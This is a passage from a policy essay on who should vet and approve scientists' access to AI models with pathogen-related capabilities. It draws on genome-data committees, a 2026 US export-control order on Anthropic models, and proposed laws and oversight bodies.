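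This is almost pure per-use authorisation, and it is practical because each scientist needs the files only once. An unnamed small organisation with very similar material told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly legal fees on the agreements. The case shows that a leading journal will accept such an arrangement, but its throughput is largely unclear because Microsoft does not report how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many IBBIS refused.

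### What human genome data suggests

Scientists have longer experience of requesting human genome data, which databases restrict to protect patients' privacy. Under the US National Institutes of Health's data-access agreement (NIH, 2026), a request names the lead researcher, an official signs on behalf of the university, and a committee decides whether to grant access. ImmPort, an immunology database, requires an identity check, approval of the intended research and a signed agreement before anyone downloads its most sensitive studies. These systems require an institution to vouch for the researcher and also require approval of the project.

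Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months, that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary or obscure, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They cite complaints rather than average waiting times, so the typical delay could be much shorter. Even so, a wait of several months would be a serious problem for a six-month grant of access to an AI model.

A reusable credential would remove some of the repetition. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, has a "passport" standard for a researcher's digital identity and access permissions, which different databases can recognise. EBRC (2026), a memo from an American consortium for engineering biology, proposes a single agreement to replace the many incompatible ones that federally funded databases now use. A credential of this kind could show an AI company that our virologist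 is a real scientist in good standing, but not whether her next study is safe.

Software could take over some of the committees' work too. If a patient's consent allows only cancer research, and both the consent and the request use the same coded terms, a program can compare them. This works when the reviewer can take the stated purpose at face value. Someone who wants to misuse a pathogen model would state an acceptable purpose, and the program would approve it.

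A high rate of agreement between such a program and a committee would also prove little by itself. If a committee approves 95% of requests, a program that approves everything agrees with it 95% of the time. A useful test would measure how many of the committee's refusals the program matched.

### Who should make the decision

At present, AI companies mostly decide who gets access. They can see how people use their models, change a rule within hours and act without waiting for a new law. But they also sell the access they restrict, and may compete with some applicants. A company could approve a large customer too easily or keep a rival waiting, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the reason. Publishing the criteria and having someone outside the company hear appeals would reduce this conflict of interest.

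Universities know their researchers far better, but they gain when their scientists get access, and relying on them leaves out scientists without a university. *BioTIER* observed in July 2026 that other fields had ways of verifying users through their institutions, but that nobody had deployed one systematically for AI biosecurity.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer an independent body, which they call the Pathogen Data Board. They object that NIH has both funded research and overseen its risks, and that local committees often judge their own colleagues. The board would include experts in AI, biology, law and ethics, and would write rules specific enough for different committees to reach the same answer. Scientists would classify their own data, a committee would check the result by a fixed deadline, and the board would take the most worrying cases. A separate tribunal would hear appeals.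 This is the fairest of the designs in theory, but only Congress could create it in full, and a board that decides on data in advance would not see how anyone used a model afterwards.

Clear rules can also be unfair to people in unusual circumstances. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, is building an AI platform for responding to new diseases and plans stricter checks for its riskier tools. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, want clear, objective criteria set in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked that decisions about who is trustworthy take account of context, and that the bodies overseeing those decisions be representative. An objective rule, such as requiring two published papers, is easy to apply and makes decisions easier to appeal, but it would exclude a capable public-health laboratory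 that has never published. One answer is to let applicants satisfy a rule in several ways and have a person decide the remaining cases. CEPI could also use its existing contracts with partners, from which it can learn more about a small laboratory than from a list of papers.

Governments have intelligence about applicants that nobody else has, and a legally required licence would bind every company, including careless ones. Feldman and colleagues would have governments vet individuals only for the riskiest models and leave monitoring to the hosts.

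### Eighteen days of state control

The United States briefly imposed a much broader licensing requirement. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans.

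The department then allowed release to specific trusted partners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to align Fable with American interests.

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of leading models (quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). The company had an interest in saying so, but the shutdown had already shown how much a single order could block. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. A foreign virologist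 who lost access therefore had no published conditions to meet and no clear way to appeal.

This was an emergency order about two models, and a licensing system planned in advance could be narrower and faster. Officials could, for example, approve whole universities instead of treating every foreign scientist as a separate export. But the order still illustrates the risk of a government taking control of access before it has the criteria or staff to admit people.

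OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience when, at the administration's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes a White House official who insisted that companies need no such permission because participation is voluntary. For a laboratory outside the group, the effect was the same as being refused a licence.

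### Appeals, secrecy and liability

Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and deadlines to each host, which is a serious gap in a scheme where one exclusion can bar a scientist from every host. British exporters bring few appeals, which suggests that handling them need not be a great burden. Explaining refusals is a harder problem, because a full explanation could show an attacker what to hide next time. A host could give its detailed reasons to an independent reviewer and a general reason to the applicant.

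A detailed project description may also reveal an applicant's secrets, such as an unpublished idea or a design that a company wants to patent, and the expert best able to judge it may work for a competitor. Reviewers could promise confidentiality and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. A yearly licence also exposes less, because applicants describe their field of work rather than each experiment.

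Few proposals settle who pays if an approved user causes harm. Toh and Jain want every use of the most capable systems to be traceable to an accountable party, but tracing a user is only the first step towards compensation. A university would refuse borderline applicants if it faced unlimited liability for everyone it vouched for, but would have less reason to check them if it faced none. Making institutions pay a capped amount for careless vetting would be a reasonable compromise, particularly if small ones could insure against it.

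### Official proposals in 2026

No US law yet specifies who may use a dangerous AI capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found in November that Congress had enacted no broad powers to regulate AI, either in general or in biology.

The nearest official rule, a White House policy of 5 November 2026, applies at a later step. It requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. The policy binds suppliers and buyers, not necessarily AI developers, but it could still stop someone who got a design from an unmonitored open model. Buyers without federal money can use uncertified suppliers, which is why a group of scientists and companies asked Congress earlier in the year to make screening compulsory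 for everyone.

Other proposals would check customers for different reasons. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that cloud companies verify anyone who rents very large amounts of computing power, to find people training dangerous models. The US Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, would require age verification for chatbot users. A company could build on that system to confirm identity, but it couldn't tell from a user's age why they want to study a virus.

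Several bills introduced in July 2026 concern the models more than their users. One would set up testing before release, and another would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Bloomberg reported the same month that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models. The regulator would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The reported plan did not include user access, though such a body could take that on later.

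The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act is a less prominent bill but may matter more for access. It would establish how competition law applies when AI companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Rivals that agree not to serve the same customer could otherwise be accused of an illegal boycott, so a shared list of excluded users may depend on clear rules.
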